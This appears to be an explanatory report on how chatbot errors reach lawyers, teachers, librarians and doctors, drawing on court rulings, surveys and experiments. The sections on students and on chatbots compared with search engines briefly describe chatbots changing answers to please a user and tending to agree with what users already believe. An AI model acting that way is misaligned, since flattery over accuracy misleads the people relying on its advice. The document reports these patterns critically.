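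The client may also have already sent or filed a document. Participants in the JUSTICE study asked chatbots to write complaint letters, refund requests and formal warnings. Once a client sends such a letter, the lawyer has to deal with an opponent who has read it, as well as with the client's belief. Filed tax returns create a similar problem, because HMRC holds taxpayers responsible for what they submit, wherever they got the idea, and can charge interest and penalties on top of the missing tax. The ATO also holds taxpayers responsible for returns prepared with AI. Courts receive documents prepared with AI too. The accountancy firm UHY describes *Elden v HMRC* (2026), in which submissions cited real cases but attached inaccurate or irrelevant extracts.

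*One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), by the charity JUSTICE, mentions anecdotal reports that advice services are struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents they receive. It also notes that quarterly claims in the county courts rose by 30% between late 2022 and late 2025, from 319,242 to 415,807. ChatGPT appeared at the start of that period, but much of the recovery from Covid also happened then, and JUSTICE doesn't claim that AI caused the rise.

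Clients who pay by the hour also pay for the time a lawyer spends correcting what a chatbot told them. Davies sometimes receives 20 pages of AI research from a client who has a single question, such as whether the court can dismiss a charge. They can discuss what happened if the client simply asks, but a client who wants every argument checked can be billed for the extra time. Some firms now write this charge into their contracts, in terms that LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026) calls "slop clauses". A client who expects to be charged may decide not to mention the chatbot.

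### What the court decided in *United States v. Heppner*

Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but a client's preparation for them may not be, even if the client assumes it is. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and his lawyers argued that the government had no right to read them.

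In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal judge Jed Rakoff agreed with the government that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents from Heppner's conversations with Claude. The privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least the first two requirements. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question, but held that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice within the meaning of the rule. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

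The lawyers also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared by a lawyer, or at a lawyer's request, for expected litigation. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. He left open the possibility that privilege would have applied if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then arguably have counted as their agent.

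A footnote in the ruling may matter more to ordinary clients. Heppner's lawyers said the documents included information they had given him. Rakoff answered that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. Clients readily share such information with chatbots. In *When Clients Bring Their Own AI* (Ritchie, 2026), an Ontario lawyer describes a client who pasted privileged legal advice into the free version of ChatGPT and asked it to respond to the issues raised. The JUSTICE participant who wanted an email in plain language did much the same. Canadian and British courts don't have to follow Rakoff, but both clients gave a lawyer's advice to an outside company.

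Other American judges don't have to follow the ruling either. Rakoff himself disagreed with an earlier decision from the same district, which had extended work product protection to material that a client prepared without a lawyer's direction. The ruling also concerned a defendant who had lawyers, and Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) note in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that federal courts have separately considered people who represent themselves. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning also covers some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

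Hatley reports that lawyers now request the other side's AI prompts in discovery, the stage of a case when each side must hand over relevant material, and that some of these requests succeed. The prompts may show what a client feared or left out. Robert (2026) reports in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that more lawyers are raising clients' AI use before they begin work. That warning comes too late for clients who consulted a chatbot before hiring a lawyer.

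## What do teachers and librarians see?

Researchers can study students more directly than patients or legal clients, because they can plant an error in a chatbot's answer and then test what the learner believes. In the main experiment of this kind, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and those who were shown errors did about half as well on practice problems as those who were not. Librarians deal mostly with references to works that do not exist. They can check these with more certainty than a doctor or lawyer can check most of what a chatbot has told a client.

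### What reaches the teacher

Few teachers have described the misconceptions that students bring from a chatbot. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) reports interviews with educators about harms from language models. Ten of the educators had noticed hallucinations themselves. One explained that pupils go home, see a misconception on ChatGPT and believe it because "the computer said it", which undoes classroom work. The educators worried most about students who use chatbots with no teacher there to correct them.

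Teachers may also miss these beliefs. A wrong answer in homework looks the same whether it came from a chatbot, a website or a guess, and students don't ask about errors they haven't noticed. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes obvious errors from convincing ones. Students could see that something was wrong when the feedback on a question about dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fishes, but they would have no such clue that a fluent explanation of a statistical concept was mistaken.

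Students' own accounts also leave out the errors they didn't recognise. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly described hallucinations in coding and technical topics, which they knew well, and they probably missed errors in other subjects. If a student objects to an answer, the chatbot may apologise and change it, but the student can't tell whether the new answer is more accurate or just more agreeable.

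### Experiments with planted errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot, read an online textbook or search the web. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and reports earned a small bonus. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in the group without errors.

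Some learners may have noticed a problem without pressing the button, but the scores suggest that many didn't notice one. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although this is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 30 points. The practice scores also don't measure how long the wrong beliefs lasted.

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner much. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Scores fell more among people with little prior knowledge of statistics, and more among women than men. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence that they could do the work (self-efficacy). A student misled by a chatbot may therefore come to office hours convinced that they are bad at statistics.

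In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the same researchers (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) then changed how the chatbot writes and found that shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed, and a warning on every reply doesn't help learners tell which replies are wrong.

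A student's trust in a chatbot is poor evidence that its advice was sound. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems, each with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Six of the recommendations contained deliberate mistakes. Students who followed more of the flawed ones trusted the assistant more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). The researchers suggest that trust and acceptance reinforce each other, but perhaps students who caught a mistake stopped trusting the assistant. Students who knew more about programming made better decisions overall. Their knowledge was most clearly linked to accepting good advice and did not significantly predict who would follow bad advice, though with only 50 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

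Students do much better when asked to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions to physics problems by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92%) and accepted the right ones in 60 of 76 (79%). Deutsch and Oca conclude that students do not reliably detect such errors, which seems harsh given these figures. But these students had taken or were taking a course in the subject, and Deutsch and Oca asked them directly whether each solution was correct. The participants in the statistics experiment were learning new material and had to suspect errors without being prompted, as most students do with homework.

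The two studies also had conflicting results on experience with AI. Heavier AI users detected fewer errors in the engineering study, but people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors in the statistics experiment.

A student who gets something wrong after using a chatbot may have had good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 66 of them, the student followed correct guidance but still got the question wrong, and in 46 the student ignored a correct suggestion and got it wrong. Students less often followed an incorrect suggestion. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues also found that people's final answers were often worse than the chatbot's advice.

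Measuring how often chatbots make mistakes requires other studies, because planted errors only show what happens after a mistake. The University of Wollongong (UOW) in Australia tested SmartTest, a chatbot that gave law students feedback on their answers. When the questions described a legal problem, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback, compared with 6% to 27% for simpler questions. *EduWild* (2026) examined 900 conversations with chatbots that teachers had configured and found that failing to follow the teacher's instructions was more common than giving incorrect content. The chatbots also often overloaded learners, for instance by asking several questions at once.

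Some researchers plant errors partly as a lesson. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children configured their own chatbots, and the system replaced replies with fluent false ones while it rated a child's instructions as poor. The children could learn that chatbots make things up, but they could also conclude that good instructions prevent it. Maguire warns in *What is an AI hallucination?*, a San Diego State University library page, that there is no evidence that better questions solve the problem.

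### Students who overestimate their understanding

A student can also be wrong about how much they have learned. A teacher can often find a misconception by asking the student to explain the subject. But a student who has read a correct explanation may repeat it well and still be unable to solve a new problem alone. The teacher will discover this only by setting a task without the chatbot.

*Beyond Access* (2026) measured how accurately undergraduate statistics students judged their own performance. The researchers subtracted the score students achieved without help from the score they gave themselves, so a positive result means overconfidence. On the fourth topic, the averages for the three groups ranged from 17 points too high to 14 points too low. Students who used a chatbot with guidance judged themselves most accurately, and they did better without help than students who had practised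 with no chatbot. On two earlier topics, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged themselves.

Other students became more confident without learning more. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of support for students learning about algorithms. Generative AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, but led to the worst quiz results of the three. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than the answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning.

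But students with access to AI don't always overrate it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. On average, students who had been free to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who had worked without it guessed too high. Many students in the first group could still have been wrong, because high and low guesses cancel out in an average.

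### Where chatbots helped

In the same experiment, access to AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. The group that had worked without AI scored 56.3%, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, which is about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

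The gains lasted among students who used AI mainly to explain concepts and faded among those who had it write their essays. But only 9% of the AI users had it write their essays, probably fewer than ten people. Students also chose how to use the tool, so the more diligent ones may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The chatbot presumably made some mistakes in this experiment too, but the students still did better on average.

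*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, in British classrooms where experts supervised the chats. After a mistake, 91.2% of students who talked to a human tutor solved the problem on their second attempt, compared with 65.4% of those who received a prewritten hint. Students who talked to LearnLM did about as well as those with a human tutor. When supervisors edited a message, they typically changed only a few words, but students who use a chatbot at home have no one to correct its messages.

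The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* worked without such supervision on every message. It asked guiding questions after each mistake, and learners resolved 64% of their errors with its help.

### Requests for works that do not exist

In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large archive, warned that chatbots were inventing references to its records. The ICRC's *Important notice* mentions made-up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. One invented title was the "Journal of International Relief", according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* in Scientific American.

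Chatbots can refuse to answer, so the notice's claim that they always produce an answer is too strong. *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (Ojala, 2026) describes a test in which a journalist asked three chatbots to define a made-up idiom about ketchup and mustard. Claude refused, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave definitions.

Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Falls said that some of these questions include invented citations. The 15% would also include an email about a real record that someone used ChatGPT to write, though people sometimes repeat the figure as the share of requests for imaginary works. The estimate comes from one library's staff, who have to guess from the text whether a chatbot wrote it.

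Other libraries describe the same problem without giving counts. Ojala expected the requests to decline as people learned about hallucinations, but they kept coming. In Jinio and Lastimosa's *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, library workers describe how much time they now spend verifying and correcting plausible but wrong information, though the study rests on 19 Reddit comments. Williams (2025) invited academic library workers to take part in a study of "ghost" articles, which could provide firmer evidence.

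Some people who ask librarians for an invented book have never consulted a chatbot. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, reference librarian Eddie Kristan said such requests increased in summer 2025, after newspapers printed a reading list that a freelancer had made with AI. Ten of the list's 15 books did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*. These readers had trusted a newspaper, so asking them whether they used AI would not have revealed the source.

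### Patrons who disbelieve the librarian

Some patrons don't accept that the work is imaginary. Alison Macrina, director of the Library Freedom Project, told 404 Media that librarians report patrons getting defensive about a chatbot's recommendations. The ICRC evidently expects suspicion too, since its notice states that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". Gizmodo reports that Falls has encountered this disbelief, but the Scientific American article doesn't mention it.

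Macrina was drawing on early results from the project's own survey, which received 555 responses from library workers in September and October 2025. *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) lists "unquestioning belief in AI summaries" among the effects these workers see in patrons, but gives no percentage. The survey invitation, which a librarian reposted in *LFP* (Guild, 2025), described the project's "skeptical approach" and its focus on harms, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The survey shows that some librarians meet such patrons, but it can't measure how common they are.

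Other patrons are easier to convince. Futurism quotes a librarian who was looking up a list of citations for a student and found nothing for the first three. When the librarian asked where the list came from, the student admitted it was from Google's AI summary.

### How a librarian checks

To find a book, Kristan searches the library's own catalogue by title, then WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. If neither lists it, he becomes suspicious. The item could still be a zine or a broadcast, which libraries often don't catalogue, but a conventional book should be listed.

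To check a cited article, the University of Nebraska Medical Center advises searching for the exact title in quotation marks and looking for the author's list of publications. *Asking AI To Find Research Literature?*, a college library's guide, recommends checking the table of contents for the cited volume and issue on the journal's website. If another article occupies those pages, the reference is wrong and may be invented. UAGC Library tells students to be careful with a title that repeats the wording of their assignment.

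The librarian has to check that the details of a reference belong together, because an invented reference often combines parts of real ones. The author may exist and write about the subject, and the journal may be real, but the author never published that article there. A wrong DOI, the code that identifies an article online, doesn't prove that the article is fake, because a specialist quoted in Longreads has found that AI also invents DOIs for real articles.

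A citation in someone else's bibliography is weak evidence that a work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. Retraction Watch describes a librarian who looked up all 14 references in a published medical article and found that 12 did not exist. Google Scholar also lists invented works that other papers have cited, as Ojala notes, so a search result confirms that a work exists only if it leads to the work itself.

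People make mistakes in references too. Ojala describes how someone mistook the Czech title of an 1887 paper on dysentery, "O uplavici", for the author's name. Nobody corrected the error until 1938. The paper was real, but a search for other works by Uplavici would not have revealed the mistake. Librarians therefore also search by subject before they conclude that a work does not exist.

Even after all these steps, a librarian can't strictly prove that something was never published. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WKAR, in *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, that she can only show patrons where a real article would be and that it isn't there. This is usually enough for published work.

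An invented reference is the easiest chatbot error to check, because whether a source exists doesn't depend on the client's circumstances. The surgeon who faced the demand for 30 lymph nodes had to know the studies and the patient's tumour, but a librarian can look up an article on stomach cancer without knowing any medicine. The patron can repeat the search. Archival references are harder to check because a letter may exist in a single copy that no shared catalogue lists. Falls says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

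The check also shows only whether the reference exists. A search would have confirmed that the cases in *Elden v HMRC* were real without revealing the faulty extracts. Someone has to read the source to learn whether it supports the claim.

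## What did research on internet searching by patients find?

Patients were bringing information from the internet to doctor's visits long before chatbots existed. Murray, Lo and colleagues (2003) surveyed 1,050 American doctors for *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* and found that 85% had had a patient do this. That is more than the two-thirds of Saudi doctors who had seen a patient who used AI, although the Saudi survey asked about only six months.

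Since about 2000, researchers have studied internet-informed patients, who look up health information online before a consultation. They looked at how doctors and patients related to each other afterwards, and some tested whether searching made people more accurate or more anxious.

### Effects on the relationship with the doctor

*Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) reviewed 18 studies, most of them based on patients' accounts. *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients* (Lu and Schulz, 2024) reviewed 22 studies of doctors' views, mainly from Europe and North America. In four of the surveys in these reviews, respondents said how online information affected the doctor-patient relationship.

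| Who answered | Better | No effect or neutral | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed cancer patients, Australia | 24% | 40% | 8% |
| Adults who searched for health information, Italy | 13.4% | Most | 8.1% |
| Doctors who had met such patients, United States | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Doctors, South Korea | 16.6% | 42.6% | 25.6% |

Some respondents gave other answers or none, so not every row adds up to 100%. Only the South Korean doctors saw harm more often than benefit.

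Patients were more positive when they had talked to the doctor about what they found. In a Saudi clinic, 45% of 801 patients had searched the internet before coming. Nearly three-quarters of them discussed it with the doctor, and 72% of those who did thought it had helped the relationship. In an American study of rheumatology patients, both doctors and patients were more satisfied with appointments where information from the internet came up, even if the patient never said where it was from.

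This doesn't show that the discussion caused the satisfaction. Patients who already get on well with a doctor are probably more willing to mention what they have read, and may be more forgiving of how the doctor responds. In interviews with psychiatric patients in Vienna, those with a good relationship mostly described the doctor's reaction as positive, even when the doctor had been evasive or openly critical.

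### Why patients kept their searching to themselves

In the Italian survey, only a quarter of the people who searched told their general practitioner what they had found. In the studies that Tan and Goonawardene reviewed, the most common reason patients kept quiet was fear that the doctor would feel challenged. Other patients had brought up their searches before and met resistance. Some were embarrassed because they weren't sure they had understood what they read, and others didn't want to interrupt the doctor or use up the appointment.

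Many of these patients still used the information. They asked extra questions, or suggested a diagnosis or a test without saying where the idea came from. Some said nothing and compared the doctor's advice with what they had read.

The patients who told their doctors what they had read online were probably not the ones who most needed help. In a telephone survey of 3,209 Americans, people who rated themselves good at judging online health information were more likely to take it to a doctor. A larger American survey found that people who had trouble understanding or trusting what they read were no more likely than others to ask for guidance. Doctors may therefore have seen only part of the confusion that searching caused.

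Older Canadians told interviewers what made it easier to raise the subject. It helped if a relative came along, or if the doctor asked.

### How doctors responded

Lu and Schulz sort doctors' responses into two strategies, participative and defensive. Participative doctors show interest in what the patient found, go through it with them, admit gaps in their own knowledge and recommend better websites. Defensive doctors refuse to discuss the information or dismiss it, and some send the patient to a specialist or suggest charging extra. One Swiss gynaecologist cut patients short by telling them that "on the Web you find everything and its opposite".

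The same doctor may welcome online research by one patient and react badly to it from another. Canadian family doctors welcomed patients who read about a diagnosis they already had, but became frustrated with those who had diagnosed themselves and made up their minds. Swiss doctors said they grew defensive when a patient seemed to understand little of the material or showed no respect for their expertise.

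Doctors said they were defensive out of concern for the patient's safety, but pride may also be a reason. In surveys from three countries, about a fifth of doctors felt that internet-informed patients challenged their authority. In *Physicians' Motives for Professional Internet Use* (2012), doctors rated their agreement with various concerns from 1 to 7. Concern about wrong or misunderstood information averaged 5.5 and concern about losing authority only 2.8, though people may be reluctant to admit to worrying about their authority.

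The doctor's reaction seems to matter to patients. When patients in the American telephone survey thought the doctor felt threatened, 49% were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation, although only 4% thought the relationship had got worse. But the reaction may not have caused the dissatisfaction, since a hostile patient may provoke a defensive response and also be unhappy for other reasons. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to respond in one way or the other, and neither review describes such a trial. Most of the evidence on doctors' strategies comes from their own descriptions of what they do. An exception is a study of 21 recorded consultations, in which cancer specialists encouraged patients to use the internet and helped them find reliable sites.

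### Did searching make people more accurate or more anxious?

Levine and Mehrotra (2021) ran the largest test of accuracy, reported in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*. They randomly assigned each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 short descriptions of a health problem and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. Participants named up to three likely diagnoses, chose how urgently to seek care, and rated their anxiety and confidence. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

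| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Correct urgency of care | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Anxiety (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 |

About 85% of participants kept their original diagnosis after searching the internet. Another 9.6% switched from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one, and 5.4% switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

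Participants were randomly assigned a case description, but all of them searched, so we don't know how many would have improved just by thinking about the case a second time. Reading about an imaginary illness is also less frightening than having symptoms, although participants reported more anxiety about the more serious cases.

For *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) recruited 300 people with new, less urgent symptoms in two Baltimore emergency departments. While the patients waited, a third searched with Google as usual, a third used Google without its special health features, and a third didn't search. Each patient then listed the three most likely diagnoses. In the two search groups, 27.0% and 28.3% of patients listed at least two of the clinician's top three diagnoses, compared with 23.8% of those who didn't search. The difference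 was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

Anxiety did not rise in any group. However, the researchers measured it only before and after the whole visit, so they would have missed any anxiety that the search caused and the doctor then relieved. Patients searched for only about four minutes, and nearly half of all participants had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, including half of the group that was not supposed to search. Some of the researchers also worked for Google, whose search engine the trial tested.

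Only 13 of the 300 patients mentioned anything they had found online. Nine of them were worried about a diagnosis that the clinician was also considering. The clinicians thought that what these patients brought up had helped clinicians and patients make decisions together, even though most clinicians had said beforehand that they disliked patients bringing search results.

### Searches that turn to serious illness

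Average anxiety can stay the same even when some people become calmer and others more frightened. Research on cyberchondria, which is repeated online health searching that raises anxiety and is hard to stop, is about the people who become more frightened.

*Cyberchondria* (2009), a study by Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz, counted how often web pages about headaches mentioned caffeine withdrawal, tension and brain tumours as possible causes. Brain tumours made up 3% of these mentions in a random sample of 40 million web pages, but 26% in the top ten results for "headache" on Microsoft's search engine. Only about one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, so a reader who takes the results as a list of likely diagnoses will be badly misled. Almost a quarter of the people in the researchers' survey said they often or always read results that way.

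White and Horvitz examined 11 months of search logs from 8,732 people who had looked up at least one of 12 common symptoms. A program classified what each person searched for next. Going from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment" counted as an escalation, while going from "headache" to "caffeine withdrawal" counted as a move to a harmless explanation. Of 11,158 sessions, 5.3% escalated, 7.4% moved to a harmless explanation and 87.3% did neither.

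The program missed many cases. When the researchers read 250 of the unchanged sessions themselves, they found a serious illness in 31% and a common explanation in 18%. If the other unchanged sessions were similar, about a third of all sessions involved a serious illness. But in almost half of the cases they found by hand, the person had typed the serious illness before or with the symptom, so the search engine may not have given them the idea.

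Of the 700 people whose searches went in either direction, only 21 had searches that went in both. White and Horvitz suggest that some people are predisposed to escalate. This is plausible, but people in the study averaged only about two sessions involving a symptom, so they had little opportunity to search in both directions.

The logs also don't show what anyone felt. A person who searches for brain tumours may be frightened, curious or looking on behalf of a friend. White and Horvitz acknowledged this and widened their definition of cyberchondria to include a heightened interest in serious illness.

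Researchers surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, about a tenth of those they invited, and asked about anxiety. *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms* (2019) reports that 38.4% said their anxiety had increased after an online health search. About seven in ten of those who had experienced an escalation said they had, at least once, still been researching serious illnesses weeks or months later, but most of them said this happened "rarely", and only 7% said "often" or "always". The 2019 paper overstates this finding, reporting simply that seven in ten were still doing this research weeks or months later.

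### How researchers measure cyberchondria

*The Doctor Is In(ternet)* (2022) notes that neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists cyberchondria as a mental disorder. Researchers mostly measure it with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a questionnaire that McElroy and Shevlin published in 2014. Its 33 statements fall into five parts, and people rate how well each statement describes them.

| Part | What a high score means |
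|---|---|
| Compulsion | Searching interrupts work, social life or other activities |
| Distress | Searching leaves the person anxious or unable to relax |
| Excessiveness | The person looks up the same symptom again and again, on many sites |
| Reassurance | The person takes what they found to a doctor for reassurance |
| Mistrust of medical professionals | The person trusts their own research over the doctor's opinion |

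A high total score can therefore mean different things. A patient who openly discusses a search with the doctor scores higher on reassurance, although such discussions were associated with greater satisfaction in the studies above. The mistrust part fits poorly with the rest in several studies, and a shorter version with 12 statements omits it, leaving four parts.

*The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria* (McMullan, Berle and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 studies with 7,373 participants. People with more health anxiety, meaning they worried more about being seriously ill, tended to search more for health information (a correlation of 0.34) and to score higher on the Cyberchondria Severity Scale (0.62). Squaring these correlations shows that health anxiety shared about 12% of its variation with searching and 38% with cyberchondria.

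The second figure partly reflects overlap between the questionnaires. One measures whether searching makes people anxious and the other measures whether they are anxious about their health, so their scores will naturally correlate. McMullan and colleagues raise this problem, but note that the parts of the search scale that don't cover distress also correlate with health anxiety. The first figure avoids this overlap, but it combines studies whose correlations varied widely, from 0.07 to 0.55.

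### Why the correlation does not show that searching causes anxiety

Of the 20 studies, 18 were observational and could not show why anxiety and searching were correlated. A lump in the neck might cause a man both to worry and to spend the evening reading about lymphoma. Another person might worry first and search because of it. A third might feel fine until they read an alarming page. All three would add to the same correlation.

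Anxiety and searching may also reinforce each other. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, describe cyberchondria as a safety behaviour, something a person does to prevent a feared outcome. Looking up a symptom may bring relief for a few minutes, so the person does it again when the worry returns and never learns that the worry would have passed without searching.

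To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or change how much they search. There is still little evidence from following people over time, and *Behavioural and Contextual Predictors of Cyberchondria Severity Among Preclinical Medical Students* (2026) describes the link over time as poorly characterised. The experiments by Levine and Mehrotra and by Martin and colleagues make a large average effect on anxiety unlikely, but neither reported separate results for people with high health anxiety. *Online health research and health anxiety*, a review of studies of this group, concluded that they search more often, feel more distress afterwards and visit the doctor more. It also found that searching can relieve anxiety.

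### Treating cyberchondria

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is the obvious candidate for treating cyberchondria, because therapists already use it for health anxiety. They help patients test frightening interpretations of symptoms and see whether their anxiety fades when they check less.

Very few trials have tested treatments for cyberchondria. In a randomised trial of people with severe health anxiety, published by Newby and McElroy in 2020, cyberchondria scores fell more with online CBT than in the comparison group. The participants had sought help for health anxiety, so the result may not apply to people who search compulsively but would not describe themselves as anxious. *Managing Problematic Usage of the Internet and Related Disorders* (2021) states that no study had tested any treatment for cyberchondria, although this trial had already been published.

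Trials of CBT for health anxiety in general are only indirect evidence. One in Stockholm, described in *Personality Change following Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety*, randomly assigned 40 people to 12 weeks of online therapy and 41 to a discussion forum without active treatment. It assessed psychiatric symptoms and personality, but a patient can become less anxious and still look up every symptom. The forum group also received the therapy after 12 weeks, so the trial can't show how treated and untreated people would have compared later.

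### What doctors could expect before chatbots

By the time chatbots became popular, research had given doctors reason to expect that most patients who looked something up would be no worse off, and that some would be better prepared. Any harm would probably fall mainly on people who were already anxious about their health. Both experiments and surveys supported the expectation about patients in general, but the evidence about anxious people was mostly correlations and their own self-reports. The people in these studies had to choose and interpret web pages themselves, whereas a chatbot writes a single answer to the user's question and may agree with what the user already believes.

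## Does a chatbot shape beliefs differently from a search engine?

In the best direct comparison so far, people who used a chatbot were less likely to work out what might be wrong with a patient than people who mostly searched the web, and they were no more confident in their answers. The experiment used chatbots from 2024 and can't show which feature of a chatbot made the difference. The obvious candidates are that a chatbot writes a single answer instead of giving a list, fits the answer to the person, can ask questions back, tends to agree with the user, and often doesn't show its sources.

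### The Oxford experiment

In their experiment with written medical scenarios, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford randomly assigned the British participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and the fourth, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

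The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse. Only about a third of their final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care.

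The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at identifying the more serious conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

On average, GPT-4o and Llama 3 users were about as confident as the control group, and Command R+ users were less confident. But GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

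The control group's advantage may come more from the NHS website than from searching. In a country without such a site, or for a condition the site doesn't cover, people who search might do no better than chatbot users. AI summaries above search results were also still uncommon in the autumn of 2024, so a control group today would read many more of them.

### Where the exchange broke down

Averaged across the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named was about 26 percentage points lower in conversation than when the models worked alone. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overall fall largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from lay users. But by these figures, the larger fall came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

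In The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room.

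The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In another conversation, it recommended calling both part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

Participants were barely better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions, since 39% of the conditions in their answers were correct, compared with 34% of those the models had suggested. A few participants handled the chatbot well. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have held back a symptom on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions.

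### Do newer models close the gap?

No one seems to have repeated the Oxford experiment with models from 2026. Newer models know more medicine, but the Oxford participants already used models that did well when tested alone.

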